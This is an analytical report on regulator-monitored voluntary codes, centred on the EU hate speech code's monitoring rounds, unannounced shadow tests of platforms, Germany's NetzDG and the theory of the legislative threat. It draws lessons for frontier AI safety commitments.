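# Voluntary codes monitored by regulators: the EU platform record and what it predicts for frontier AI commitments

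## How a voluntary code monitored by a regulator works

A voluntary code is a published set of promises that companies choose to sign and may leave, with no penalty in the code itself. Sometimes a public authority checks whether the companies that sign (the signatories) keep their promises. The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, has monitored codes of this kind for online platforms since 2016, first on hate speech and then on disinformation. Governments have since asked for comparable promises from the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). The platform codes have a longer record than the AI promises, which date only from 2023, and both codes have since come under a binding law. It is therefore reasonable to look to them for evidence of what the AI commitments might achieve.

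### Between self-regulation and law

Under binding rules, a legislature sets a duty, an authority or a court enforces it, and a company that breaks it faces a penalty whether or not it agreed to the rule. Under self-regulation, companies write common rules and enforce them themselves. Co-regulation falls between the two. The *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003), between the European Parliament, Council and Commission, gave the EU common definitions of self-regulation and co-regulation. It defined self-regulation as companies, unions or associations adopting guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves". Under co-regulation, a legislative act sets the objectives and entrusts recognised parties with reaching them.

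A later law on audiovisual media, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2018/1808* (2018), loosened the definition of co-regulation. The minimum was now a "legal link" between the industry's scheme and the national legislator, and the state could step in if the scheme missed its objectives.

A monitored voluntary code fits these definitions badly. The 2016 hate speech code had no legislative act behind it, and the Commission described it as self-regulation. Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, argues that it was co-regulation from the start, because the Commission promoted the code, helped negotiate its content and designed the system for monitoring it. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, since some scholars use "co-regulation" whenever public authorities and companies both play a meaningful part, while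 others also require a role for civil society. The broader usage is better suited to examining what a regulator's involvement adds. Co-regulation here means any arrangement in which companies write or accept the detailed rules and a public authority shapes, monitors or backs them.

The choice of instrument also matters constitutionally. The 2003 agreement ruled out self-regulation and co-regulation where fundamental rights or important political options were at stake, and a code on removing speech from platforms plainly affects freedom of expression. The institutions replaced that agreement in April 2016, a month before the hate speech code appeared. The concern behind the exclusion remained, and several legal scholars have since examined how the code affects free expression.

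### The five parts of a monitored code

A monitored code needs a promise, a way to measure whether it is kept, someone to do the measuring, published results and a consequence for breaking the promise. The EU's hate speech code illustrates all five.

The code's central promise was that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube would review most hate speech notices (reports to a platform that a particular item is illegal or breaks its rules) within 24 hours and remove the content if it was illegal hate speech. An outsider can test whether the companies kept that promise. They also promised to "intensify" their work with civil society organisations, but it is much harder to say what would count as breaking that commitment.

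The measure expresses the promise as a number. The two main measures for hate speech were the 24-hour review rate, which is the share of notices that a platform assesses within 24 hours, whatever it decides, and the removal rate, which is the share of reported items that it takes down or blocks. Neither rate measures how much hate speech users see. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a non-profit that studies disinformation, raises the same problem with the disinformation code. It argues that counts of labels, deleted posts and banned accounts measure activity and mean little without a benchmark. For example, readers can't judge whether stopping ten harmful incidents is a good result without knowing how many would otherwise have happened.

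Under the hate speech code, civil society organisations monitored the platforms in rounds of about six weeks. They reported content as if they were ordinary users, tried again through a trusted channel (a reporting route open only to organisations the platform recognises) if the platform ignored them, and sent the responses to the Commission. Under the disinformation code, the companies largely reported on themselves. The difference matters because a regulator that has sponsored a code is not a neutral judge of it. According to Michalon, both the Commission and the platforms had an interest in figures that made the hate speech code look effective.

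Publication puts the figures where journalists, competitors and legislators can use them. The Commission published a report on each round of hate speech monitoring.

A voluntary code has no penalty of its own, so any consequence of breaking a promise has to come from outside the code, as bad publicity, closer attention from a regulator or new law. When Twitter left the disinformation code in 2023, Commissioner Věra Jourová accepted that the code was voluntary but warned that officials would scrutinise the company's compliance with EU law "vigorously and urgently". The DSA Observatory, a research project on EU platform law, described this as ambiguous, because signing is meant to be voluntary good practice but refusing can have legal consequences.

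The EU's 2018 directive calls for codes to have specific targets, regular and independent monitoring, and effective enforcement. *Content Moderation* (2021), a guidance note from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, also asks for independently verified benchmarks, mandatory public reporting, independent audits and sanctions, according to EU DisinfoLab's summary. EU DisinfoLab finds that the disinformation code defines neither success nor failure and has no proper mechanism for holding a platform to its commitments. EU DisinfoLab has doubted the code from the outset, so its verdict is not neutral, but the gaps it names are specific.

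### Why regulators propose codes and companies sign them

The most obvious attraction of a voluntary code for a regulator is speed, since an EU law takes years. The 2003 agreement called for "swift and flexible regulation" from these instruments, and the hate speech code was three pages long.

Expertise is another reason. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, start from the observation that politicians increasingly rely on private actors in technically complex areas because those actors know more. Frontier AI is an extreme case. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that its risks are poorly understood and change fast, that many safety practices are still new, and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. Under those conditions, a detailed rule can soon be out of date. They recommend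 law that starts with broad mandatory principles, under close supervision, and becomes more specific over time. They advise policymakers against relying on self-regulation because market incentives push developers to spend too little on safety. Still, the gap in expertise they describe also helps to explain why officials ask companies to supply the detail.

A regulator may also have no legal power to do more than ask for voluntary commitments, which requires no statute. The White House obtained safety commitments from leading AI companies in July 2023, after hearings in Congress but before Congress had passed any law on frontier models.

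Signing a code is an easy way for a company to show evidence of good conduct. EU DisinfoLab complains that a platform can join the disinformation code, claim to respect it and still fail to reduce the risks. A signatory that helps to draft the commitments can also steer them towards things it already does or can easily do. Signatories may influence how they are monitored, too. INACH, a network of organisations that monitor online hate, objected that the platforms were too involved in designing and organising the hate speech monitoring. A company may also hope that legislators will delay new laws if the code seems to work.

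### Does a code need a threat of legislation?

That last motive is the basis of the best-known theory of why such codes succeed. Political scientists call it the "shadow of hierarchy", where hierarchy means the state's power to impose rules. In *New Architecture of Experimentalist Governance*, Sabel and Zeitlin trace the idea to research on bargaining between the state, labour and capital, though they reject it as an account of how the EU governs. In this theory, the state could impose a tolerable solution but would get a better one from parties who know the subject, so it lets them negotiate and backs the result with its authority. The parties negotiate seriously because they can estimate what the state would otherwise impose. Héritier and Eckert applied the argument to self-regulation by European industry and treated a credible threat of state-imposed rules as a main condition for success.

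Suppose that keeping a promise costs a company *c*, that a law would cost it *L*, and that breaking the promise raises the probability of that law by *p*. If nothing else matters, the company gains from keeping its promise only when *c* is smaller than *p* × *L*. This simplified model shows several ways the threat of a law can fail. Legislators may be too divided to act, or the law they have in mind may be mild. With many signatories, one company's conduct may hardly affect the probability of a law, so each can leave the effort to the others. And once legislators have decided to act whatever the companies do, *p* is zero and the hope of delaying the law gives no reason to comply.

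Some evidence supports the theory. EU law allows employers' associations and trade unions to negotiate agreements that can become binding directives. Sabel and Zeitlin accept this procedure as a clear case of bargaining under threat. Employers and unions reached such agreements only when the Council and the Parliament were prepared to legislate and each side expected to do better with a negotiated deal. They had done so three times across the whole economy and three times in single sectors between the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 and the 2000s, when Sabel and Zeitlin wrote. The 2018 directive also describes a "legislative backstop" as having been important to the success of media codes, although this is the opinion of the institutions that would supply it.

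In at least one well-documented case, a threat of legislation did harm. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer, 2012) studies attempts to agree on a standard freight container for use within Europe. Firms that combined road and rail transport had a commercial interest in a common design, and in 1997 they reached a preliminary agreement on a container that could hold up to 33 pallets, compared with 25 for the comparable international container. In 2003 the Commission tried to help by proposing official recognition for the design. It also hinted at coercive legislation if the rest of the industry did not adopt it, but would not explain what it had in mind. Rumours spread of tax incentives and of a phase-out for other containers. The industry found the threat very credible, and the process began to fail almost at once. Meyer concludes that the threat had exposed a technical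 negotiation to political conflict.

The case shows that a credible threat does not always help, but it is weaker evidence about the platform codes. The container firms wanted a standard for their own business reasons, whereas a platform that reviews notices faster takes on extra work mainly for other people's benefit. A threat therefore seems more necessary for platforms.

Sabel and Zeitlin's alternative starts with a regulator that does not yet know what it wants. If the parties discover the goal only by working towards it, nobody can judge their performance against a fixed rule, because what they learn will change the rule. Accountability then means that the parties must explain their choices to peers who know enough to evaluate them. On this view, a poor monitoring result might be a reason to revise the promise as well as to blame the signatory.

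Their account still includes a form of pressure, the "penalty default", which is a rule that everyone fears more than a compromise. When talks on cross-border electricity rules stalled at the Florence Electricity Forum, for example, the Commission threatened to use its competition powers. Competition law works case by case and after the fact, so it could never have produced the detailed rules the forum needed. The threat worked because this alternative was so unworkable. Their main disagreement with Héritier is therefore that she thinks the authority could do the job itself if the private parties failed, while they think it often could not. A regulator without the expertise to write detailed tests for AI models looks more like the Commission in Florence than like an authority that could take over.

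A more modest version of the rival view is that codes build knowledge and working relationships that law can use later. A Commission official told Michalon that the hate speech monitoring was meant partly as a "trust-building process among all actors". His surveys of the monitoring organisations, which drew 27 valid answers in 2019 and 23 in 2022, offer some support for this. Roughly two-thirds of respondents said the code had significantly or considerably developed their relations with the platforms. Better relations do not necessarily mean less hate speech, though, and many of the same organisations doubted that the monitoring gave an accurate picture.

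In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) also expect self-regulation of AI to be insufficient alone, but think it may build the infrastructure that formal regulation will need. They point to EU product safety law, which has relied on standards for its technical specifications since the 1980s. Their conclusion that government must intervene is more credible because several of them worked for AI companies.

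These theories can both be partly right, but they lead to different expectations. If a code works mainly through the threat of legislation, signatories should perform better as legislation approaches and slacken when it becomes less likely. If it works mainly through learning, later law should reuse the definitions, measures and monitors that the code developed, and good practice should outlast the political pressure.

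### The two laws behind the codes

The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 sets out the duties of online services in the EU. Its heaviest duties fall on very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* explains that the largest platforms must regularly assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and public health. The DSA also provides for codes of conduct. Its preamble, quoted in Prighter's *Recital 106*, lists the hate speech and disinformation codes among the existing efforts the law could build on. According to the think tank interface, these codes are formally voluntary but can have legal consequences in practice.

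The AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. Following a code of practice is one way for providers to show that they comply.

### The cases and the questions

The main codes and commitments, in order of date, are these:

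- **May 2016:** The Commission and four companies agreed the EU hate speech code.
- **2018:** Platforms signed the first EU disinformation code, which its signatories strengthened in 2022.
- **July 2023:** Leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House.
- **May 2024:** AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- **Early 2025:** The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services brought a revised hate speech code under the DSA, as Inside Global Tech's *Introduction of the Revised Code of Conduct and the Digital Services Act* (2025) reported.
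- **July 2025:** The disinformation code took effect as a benchmark for compliance with the DSA, a change that Jahangir (2025), in *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation*, called a "strategic pivot". In the same month the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appeared.
- **2025 and 2026:** Policy in the United States moved from company pledges towards outside audits.

Four questions apply to each of them: what was measured, who measured it, what the result was, and what followed for the companies and the law.

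## The EU hate speech code and its seven monitoring rounds, 2016 to 2022

### The promise of May 2016

The hate speech code grew out of the EU's response to terrorism. On 24 March 2016, two days after the attacks in Brussels, EU justice and home affairs ministers announced that the Commission would develop a code against online hate speech by June. On 31 May the Commission presented the code jointly with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube.

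The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online* takes its definition of hate speech from a 2008 EU framework decision, which requires member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. The companies' 24-hour promise applied to "the majority of valid notifications", and they would remove content or block access to it "if necessary".

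This wording gave the companies a lot of discretion. A company could keep the promise by reviewing just over half of its notices within a day, even if it rejected every notice, because the promise covered review and not removal. The companies also agreed to check notices against their own rules first, and against national law only "where necessary".

Few outsiders had a say in the code's text. Two digital rights groups, EDRi and Access Now, complained that the negotiators had "systematically excluded" civil society and withdrew from further talks (Fortune, 2016). Member states received the text only a few days before publication, according to *The European Commission's Code of Conduct for Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online* by Bukovská (2019), a senior director at ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression.

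Instagram, Snapchat, Dailymotion and Google+ joined the code in 2018, and the French gaming forum Jeuxvideo.com joined in 2019. TikTok followed in 2020, LinkedIn in 2021, and Rakuten Viber and Twitch in 2022, according to the European Commission's *The EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*. By September 2019 the Commission estimated that signatories accounted for 96% of the EU market for platforms that hateful content might affect.

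### How a monitoring round worked

The code committed the Commission and the companies to regular assessments but set no method for them. A Commission working group agreed on a method on 5 October 2016, and the first round began five days later. According to Michalon, the Commission drew on tests that the German organisation jugendschutz.net had already run.

Each participating organisation found posts it judged illegal under its own country's law, either by searching the platforms or through complaints from the public. It reported each post as an ordinary user and, where necessary, through the trusted channel. It then recorded how long the platform took to assess the notice, whether it removed the post and whether it sent any feedback.

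The Commission calculated the rates from these records. The organisations also passed some cases to the police, prosecutors or other authorities, including 176 cases in 2022. In the later rounds, the Commission invited the companies to comment on the results and to list notices they thought were mistaken.

### Seven rounds of results

The European Commission published the first results in a short factsheet, *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2016). It used the same title for the 2017, 2018 and 2019 factsheets, and *Countering illegal hate speech online* for the last three, in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The table's final column gives the difference in removal rates between trusted and ordinary notices.

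| Round | Monitoring period | Notices | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed | Trusted-channel advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oct–Nov 2016 | 600 | 40% | 28.2% | No overall figure |
| 2 | Mar–May 2017 | 2,575 | 51.4% | 59.1% | 9.1 points |
| 3 | Nov–Dec 2017 | 2,982 | 81.7% | 70% | 10.5 points |
| 4 | Nov–Dec 2018 | 4,392 | 88.9% | 71.7% | 4.8 points |
| 5 | Nov–Dec 2019 | 4,364 | 90.4% | 71% | 16.2 points |
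| 6 | Mar–Apr 2021 | 4,543 | 81% | 62.5% | 13.5 points |
| 7 | Mar–May 2022 | 3,634 | 64.4% | 63.6% | 25.4 points |

The removal rate was slightly higher a year before the fifth round, although the Commission usually describes 2020 as the peak. It published the fifth round's results in June 2020, using notices sent in late 2019. The 2016 baseline needs a small correction because 44 of the 600 notices went to platforms that had not signed the code. The removal rate for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube alone was about 30%.

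The averages hide large differences between companies. Each cell in the next table gives the 24-hour review rate, then the removal rate, both in per cent.

| Round | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter | Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 / 28.3 | 60.8 / 48.5 | 23.5 / 19.1 | – | – |
| 2 | 57.9 / 66.5 | 42.6 / 66 | 39 / 37.4 | – | – |
| 3 | 89.3 / 79.8 | 62.7 / 75 | 80.2 / 45.7 | – | – |
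| 4 | 92.6 / 82.4 | 83.8 / 85.4 | 88.3 / 43.5 | 77.4 / 70.6 | – |
| 5 | 95.7 / 87.6 | 81.5 / 79.7 | 76.6 / 35.9 | 91.8 / 42 | – |
| 6 | 81.5 / 70.2 | 88.8 / 58.8 | 81.8 / 49.8 | 62.4 / 66.2 | 82.5 / 80.1 |
| 7 | 63.8 / 69.1 | 83.3 / 90.4 | 54.3 / 45.4 | 56.9 / 58.4 | 91.7 / 60.2 |

Twitter removed less than half of the content the organisations reported in every round, even when it reviewed almost nine in ten notices within a day. Microsoft is missing from the table because no organisation sent it a notice in any of the seven rounds. The monitoring therefore did not test whether Microsoft, one of the four founding signatories, kept its promise.

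Only YouTube reviewed a clear majority of notices in time in the first round, and only Facebook did in the second. From the third round onwards, every company with enough notices to assess met the target, even in 2022, after the average had fallen by 26 points in two rounds. The European Commission correctly reported that year that all the companies were "on target". Twitter had the lowest score, 54.3%, down from 88.3% in 2018, but both scores counted equally as meeting the target.

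The code set no target for removals, but the Commission described Twitter's 35.9% removal rate in the fifth round as "not in target" without explaining what the target was.

The 2022 round also produced the widest gap between the two reporting channels. The published figures imply that platforms removed about 83% of what organisations reported through trusted channels and about 58% of what they reported as ordinary users, compared with about 72% and 59% a year earlier. The comparison is rough because organisations often used the trusted channel for posts that a platform had already ignored. That would tend to make the trusted cases harder, so the true difference in treatment may have been larger.

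In 2022 Facebook disputed 15.5% of the notices it received, Instagram 16.4% and YouTube 3%, saying the content broke neither their rules nor local law. The Commission reasonably concluded that hate speech is complex to assess, but disagreement accounts for only part of what stayed online. Facebook left up 30.9% of the reported content, about twice the share it disputed.

### What the two rates leave out

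From the third round onwards, the Commission stated that its figures were not meant to represent the amount or types of illegal hate speech. The organisations chose what to report according to their resources and interests, and their choices could change the results substantially. In the third round, the removal rate for Germany was 100%, based on 45 notices from a single organisation.

In the fifth round, one Lithuanian LGBT organisation sent 1,002 of the 4,364 notices, and platforms removed 94.1% of the content reported from Lithuania. Without those notices, the overall removal rate falls from 71% to about 64%. The same adjustment gives about 70% for the round before and just over 60% for the round after. In the adjusted figures, the decline in removals began in 2019, a round earlier than in the headline figures, and was more gradual.

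Even a perfect sample of notices would not have measured the prevalence of hate speech, since a platform could remove every reported post within an hour while far more circulated unreported. The Commission acknowledged in 2019 that the scale of online hate speech in Europe needed more research and data. It cited one study of about 175 "haters" whose output fell from 60,000 hateful tweets in 2016 to 7,400, but a decline among known offenders is little evidence of how other users behaved.

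The monitoring also did not count wrongful removals. The organisations reported only content they considered illegal, so a platform that deleted everything anyone reported would have scored 100%. Figures that Facebook gave the Commission suggest that mistakes were common. Between January and March 2019, it received 1.1 million appeals over content it had acted on as hate speech, and it restored 130,000 items after reviewing them again.

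The 24-hour rate is also hard to reconcile with what outsiders can observe. Normally an outsider can tell that a platform has reviewed a notice only if the post disappears or the platform replies. In 2021 YouTube removed 58.8% of the reported content and replied to 7.3% of notices, so at most 66% of notices showed either sign of review. Yet the Commission recorded that YouTube had assessed 88.8% of notices within a day. The organisations may have checked the dashboard where YouTube shows users what happened to their reports, or the Commission may have excluded notices with no known review time. The Commission does not explain the difference in its published method.

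### The free-expression objection

Critics of the code worried more about who was deciding what people could say than about how fast companies acted. Kuczerawy, a legal scholar whom Michalon cites, asked in the title of a 2017 article whether the code was "state interference by proxy". The worry is that a government can get a private company to suppress speech that the government itself could suppress only with a law or a court order.

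Bukovská criticizes the code for letting companies rather than courts judge whether a post is illegal. Police can press a company to remove lawful content that they have no power to ban, and the code does not require companies to let users appeal when their posts are removed. She also thinks the underlying EU definition is too broad because it covers incitement to "hatred", which is an opinion or emotional state. International law requires states to prohibit incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

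The companies' rules widen the scope further. The code asks them to prohibit "hateful conduct", a term that Bukovská says could include mere vulgar abuse. Cavaliere's *Digital Platforms and the Rise of Global Regulation of Hate Speech* compares the platforms' terms of use with legal standards and finds that the code significantly increases the range of speech that companies may remove. Cavaliere concludes that it is legitimate to regard the platforms as regulators of speech in their own right.

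The European Commission replied in its *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019) that a removal rate of just over 70% was satisfactory, because the line between illegal and protected speech is hard to draw and depends on context. It had found that in late 2018 platforms removed 85.5% of content calling for murder or violence against a group, but only 58.5% of content that used defamatory words or pictures. The Commission said this difference suggested that reviewers were assessing posts "scrupulously and with full regard to protected speech".

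The difference between the two categories is evidence against the claim that platforms deleted whatever activists reported. It does not show that they made the right decisions, since they may have removed lawful posts and left illegal ones up. Bukovská's reading of the removal rate as a measure of how often the companies and the organisations agreed is more convincing. The Commission never said what the right rate would be, although it treated 72% as satisfactory and a fall to 63% as a problem.

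The Commission had a weaker answer to the question of who decides. The code's preamble restates the principle that freedom of expression protects speech that may "offend, shock or disturb", but none of the companies' commitments puts that principle into practice. Facebook's own figures show that it offered appeals, though the code did not require it to.

### Germany's task force and the law that followed

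Germany tried a voluntary arrangement at about the same time and abandoned it much sooner. The federal justice ministry formed a task force on illegal online hate speech in 2015, according to *Löschung rechtswidriger Hassbeiträge bei Facebook, YouTube und Twitter* (2016), though Michalon dates it to 2016. Google, Facebook and Twitter promised to delete illegal hate posts promptly and to make reporting easy. The justice and family ministries then paid jugendschutz.net, which works to protect young people online, to check whether the companies kept their promises. *Löschung rechtswidriger Hassbeiträge* covers the first full test.

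The organisation reported illegal posts as an ordinary user and checked them after 24 hours, 48 hours and a week. On YouTube and Twitter, it then used an accredited account to report any posts that were still online. After another week it emailed the company directly. It ran a trial in spring 2016 and then two eight-week tests, one in summer 2016 and one in January and February 2017.

Between those two tests, YouTube's removal rate for posts reported by ordinary users rose from 10% to 90%. Facebook's fell from 46% to 39%, and Twitter's stayed at 1%. The government turned to legislation. *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, an article on the companies' first reports under the resulting law, says the law followed several failed attempts at self-regulation.

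Germany's parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act, known as the NetzDG, in the summer of 2017. The law applies to platforms that have over 2 million users and gives them 24 hours to remove illegal content, or a week if the case is complex. Companies must also report on complaints twice a year, and those that fail to comply risk fines of up to €50 million, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *German Companies Report on the Implementation of New Hate Speech Law* (2018).

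The EU's monitoring produced much better results for Germany. In the spring 2017 round, only weeks after the last German test, platforms removed 80.1% of the content reported there. Jugendschutz.net itself had sent 112 of the 165 German notices. The two results are not strictly comparable, since the EU figure combined ordinary and trusted reports and the mix of platforms and posts may have differed. But the German test results gave a government good reason to legislate, while the Commission presented its second round as "significant progress".

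When the third round showed another large improvement, technology companies said it made laws like Germany's unnecessary, according to DW's *Social media firms step up hate speech removal* (2018). A year later, the Commission headed its factsheet with the claim that the fourth evaluation "confirms self-regulation works".

Binding law did not solve the measurement problem. In its second report under Germany's NetzDG, covering the second half of 2018, Facebook stated that the share of complaints leading to deletion had risen from 21% to 35%. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, noted that complaints had fallen while the number of deleted or blocked posts stayed roughly the same. In November and December 2018, Facebook removed 82.4% of what the EU's monitoring organisations reported. Much of the difference between 35% and 82.4% probably comes from who complained and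 which form they used.

Another weakness of both the law and the code is that they depend on someone reporting a post. *New school speech regulation as a regulatory strategy against hate speech*, a study of the NetzDG, finds that hate speech will often escape deletion for this reason. It also notes that faster deletion does not address other causes of hate speech, including recommendation algorithms that promote hateful ideologies. The German law did add a penalty, which gave platforms a much stronger reason to staff their review teams.

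### Why the rates rose and then fell

The Commission attributed the early rise to the companies' investment. By 2019 Facebook reported about 15,000 people working on content review of all kinds, and Google more than 10,000. Facebook had also increased its number of trusted organisations in Europe from 9 to 51, and YouTube from 10 to 46. But Bukovská suggests that the organisations may have learned which posts broke the companies' rules and reported more of those, or that the companies may have agreed to more requests during the monitoring to show goodwill.

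The larger sample cannot fully explain the increase. In Italy, the anti-discrimination office UNAR sent all the notices in both of the first two rounds, and the removal rate rose from 3.6% to 81.7% in about six months. In Austria, where the anti-racism organisation ZARA did all the reporting, the rate rose from 11.4% to 76.1%. Platforms had clearly changed how they handled these organisations' notices, although the figures do not establish whether other users benefited.

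The threat of legislation probably helped too. The biggest jump in the 24-hour review rate, from 51.4% to 81.7%, came between the spring and the end of 2017, just after Germany had adopted a law with its own 24-hour deadline. Twitter's rate doubled over the same period. Companies could have used the staff and systems they added for Germany in other countries. But removals had already doubled by May 2017, before the German parliament voted, so the law cannot explain all of the improvement.

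The later fall is harder to explain. In the European Commission's press release on the final round, *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022), Commissioners Věra Jourová and Didier Reynders urged companies to devote enough resources to the task but did not say what had caused the fall.

Changes in the sample explain some of the decline. The share of notices sent through trusted channels fell from 42% in the fifth round to 24% in 2022. Had it stayed at 42%, the 2022 removal rate would have been about 68%, not far below the peak. The drop in review speed is more robust to this change. Even if platforms had reviewed every trusted notice within a day and no ordinary notices at all, the shift between channels would account for only about 18 of the 26 points that the 24-hour rate lost.

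Between 2018 and 2022, the removal rate for calls to murder or violence fell from 85.5% to 69.6%, while the rate for defamatory words and pictures hardly changed, at 58.5% and 59.1%. This suggests that greater care about lawful speech does not explain why platforms removed less. Unless the organisations had started to report threats that were much less clear-cut, the platforms were getting worse at handling the most serious content.

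The pandemic may have contributed. According to Michalon, some monitoring organisations thought it had distracted platforms from hate speech. This explanation fits the 2021 round better than the 2022 round, when the 24-hour rate fell by another 17 points.

The two weaker rounds may also have a political explanation. In June 2020, when the Commission announced the best review rate of the series, Jourová called the code a "success story" and said in the same statement that the time was ripe for legislation, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes EU Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* records. The Commission proposed the DSA that December, and both weaker rounds came afterwards, when good results could hardly prevent a law. The theory of the legislative threat would predict this decline if companies had been complying mainly to avoid regulation.

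Only timing supports that account, though, and not every company fits it. From 2021 to 2022, TikTok got faster at reviewing notices, and YouTube's removal rate rose from 58.8% to 90.4%. A company that expected the DSA to impose similar duties also had some reason to maintain its systems. At most, the results show that average performance fell even though binding law was approaching.

All of these explanations rely on the official figures being a fair record of what the platforms did during each round. The figures don't show whether the platforms behaved the same way in the other 46 weeks of the year, which the monitoring organisations began to test for themselves in 2018.

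## Tests of the hate speech code that platforms were not told about

Many of the organisations that carried out the official monitoring suspected that platforms behaved better during it. The Commission withheld the exact dates of each round but told companies the broader period, which an official defended to Michalon as a matter of transparency. Companies could probably work out the exact dates. In 2021 the organisations collected about a hundred cases per country in six weeks, according to Feijoo and Berecz's *Monitoring Report 2021* (2021), and several organisations told Michalon that platforms could detect unusual reporting of this kind. One interviewee said that nobody in the relevant company departments took sick leave or holidays "during the testing period". A Commission official accepted that companies probably knew when a round was under way, but disputed that this affected how they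 handled hate speech.

Michalon's surveys asked the organisations whether the Commission's reports accurately represented how platforms regularly dealt with hate speech. Most respondents doubted the official figures but did not reject them outright, and the average rating was 2.70 out of 5 in 2019 and 2.74 in 2022. Individual ratings changed more than the averages did. Of the 15 organisations whose answers Michalon could trace across both surveys, six raised their rating by a point and four lowered it by a point.

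From 2019, some of the same organisations tested their suspicion by using the Commission's method to monitor platforms without telling them. They call this shadow or silent monitoring. The EU funded most of this work. The organisations had an interest in the outcome, since they wanted platforms to remove more hate speech and received money to monitor them.

### The tests of 2019, 2020 and 2021

The first test ran from 6 May to 21 June 2019. INACH and sCAN, a project led by the French anti-racism organisation Licra, reported 432 posts to Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram as ordinary users. They then used trusted channels to report 90 of the posts that had stayed online. The platforms removed or restricted 70.6% of the posts, only 1.1 percentage points below the rate in the official round of late 2018.

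That figure leaves out three countries. According to *The Outliers* (Berecz, 2019), Facebook removed none of 52 reported posts in Poland. In Greece, three platforms together removed or restricted 2 of 36, and in Slovakia, Facebook removed 31 of 50. INACH published these results separately, partly because the sCAN project had not funded the three organisations and partly so that an average would not hide them. Including them lowers the overall rate to about 59%.

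The lower figure does not prove that platforms enforced the code less strictly when they did not know they were being tested. The co-founder of the Polish organisation attributed it to the government pressing Facebook to leave extremist content online, and that pressure would presumably have continued during an official round. The Commission did not publish each platform's results by country, so outsiders could not check whether official rounds in Poland also produced low figures.

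The next test allowed a closer comparison because it began in January 2020, about a month after an official round. INACH's *Monitoring Report* (2020) covers 484 posts, of which the platforms removed 58%. The official figure had been 71%, which is 13 points higher, although INACH put the drop at almost ten points. The platforms showed signs of reviewing 44.2% of ordinary notices within 24 hours, compared with an official rate of 90.4%.

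This difference in speed is probably exaggerated. INACH counted a notice as reviewed only if the platform removed the post or replied. After a week, 46.7% of notices still showed no sign of review. If platforms had reviewed all of those within a day but left the posts up without replying, the true 24-hour review rate would have been about 91%.

Twitter's replies are better evidence, because INACH measured them the same way both times. In the official round, Twitter replied to 82% of ordinary notices within 24 hours. In the unannounced test, it replied to 2 of 127 (1.6%). A different selection of posts could hardly explain such a large fall. Twitter may have changed its automatic replies in between, but in the unannounced test of 2019 it had also answered only 45% of notices within a day. Of the three rounds, Twitter therefore replied fastest in the only one where it could have known about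 the monitoring.

The 2021 test had a better design. Five organisations reported 658 posts between 19 April and 7 May, starting five days after the official round had ended. *First Shadow Monitoring Report 2021* (Feijoo and Berecz, 2021) compared the results with those of the official round in the same five countries. The removal rate was only slightly lower, at 60.5% compared with 62.8%, but the 24-hour review rate dropped from 88.1% to 75.6%. Platforms replied to 45.7% of notices, down from 64.1%.

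Part of the drop in speed came from YouTube, whose 24-hour rate fell from 100% to zero. But YouTube did not reply to any notice in either period, and it left about half of the posts online even during the official round, so the 100% is as hard to explain as its EU-wide rate that year. The organisations must have recorded the missing replies differently in the two exercises, so the comparison is useless as evidence of how fast YouTube worked.

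### The 2022 test, platform by platform

The 2022 test ran from 23 May to 10 June, starting ten days after the last official round ended. Five organisations, from France, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Romania, reported 269 posts. *Final Shadow Monitoring Report 2022* (Schoorl and Feijoo, 2022) gives the results as percentages, so the numbers of notices in the table are approximate.

| Platform | Notices | Removed, official | Removed, unannounced | Reviewed in 24 hours, official | Reviewed in 24 hours, unannounced |
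|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 124 | 60.7% | 60.8% | 41.8% | 36.3% |
| Twitter | 63 | 43.2% | 39.2% | 45.0% | 22.2% |
| Instagram | 40 | 45.1% | 43.8% | 23.2% | 60.0% |
| TikTok | 19 | 48.6% | 57.9% | 81.5% | 73.7% |
| YouTube | 19 | 91.9% | 36.8% | 63.8% | 0% |

The official columns come from Schoorl and Feijoo (2022), *Monitoring Report 2022*. They differ from the Commission's totals because they cover only the 19 organisations that INACH and Licra coordinated, and a little over half of the notices in the official round. Compared with these figures, Instagram seems to have reviewed notices much faster when it did not know about the test, but the European Commission recorded a 24-hour rate of 56.9% for all organisations, almost the same as the 60% in the unannounced test. Facebook's removal rate in the unannounced test was the same as in the official columns but about eight points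 below the Commission's figure.

YouTube's removals fell sharply by either comparison. The sample was tiny, with YouTube removing about 7 of 19 posts (36.8%), so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 19% to 59%. Even 59% is far below 91.9%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. But the interval accounts only for random variation, not for differences in which organisations reported to YouTube or what they reported.

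YouTube's zero for 24-hour reviews is much weaker evidence. It means that YouTube replied to none of the notices, but in the official round it had replied to only 8% of notices from ordinary users. If all 19 notices came from ordinary users, the chance of no reply at that rate would be about one in five. By Schoorl and Feijoo's count, YouTube replied to 70.1% of notices in the official round, which would make the silence more suspicious, but that count is hard to reconcile with the Commission's overall figure of 13.5%.

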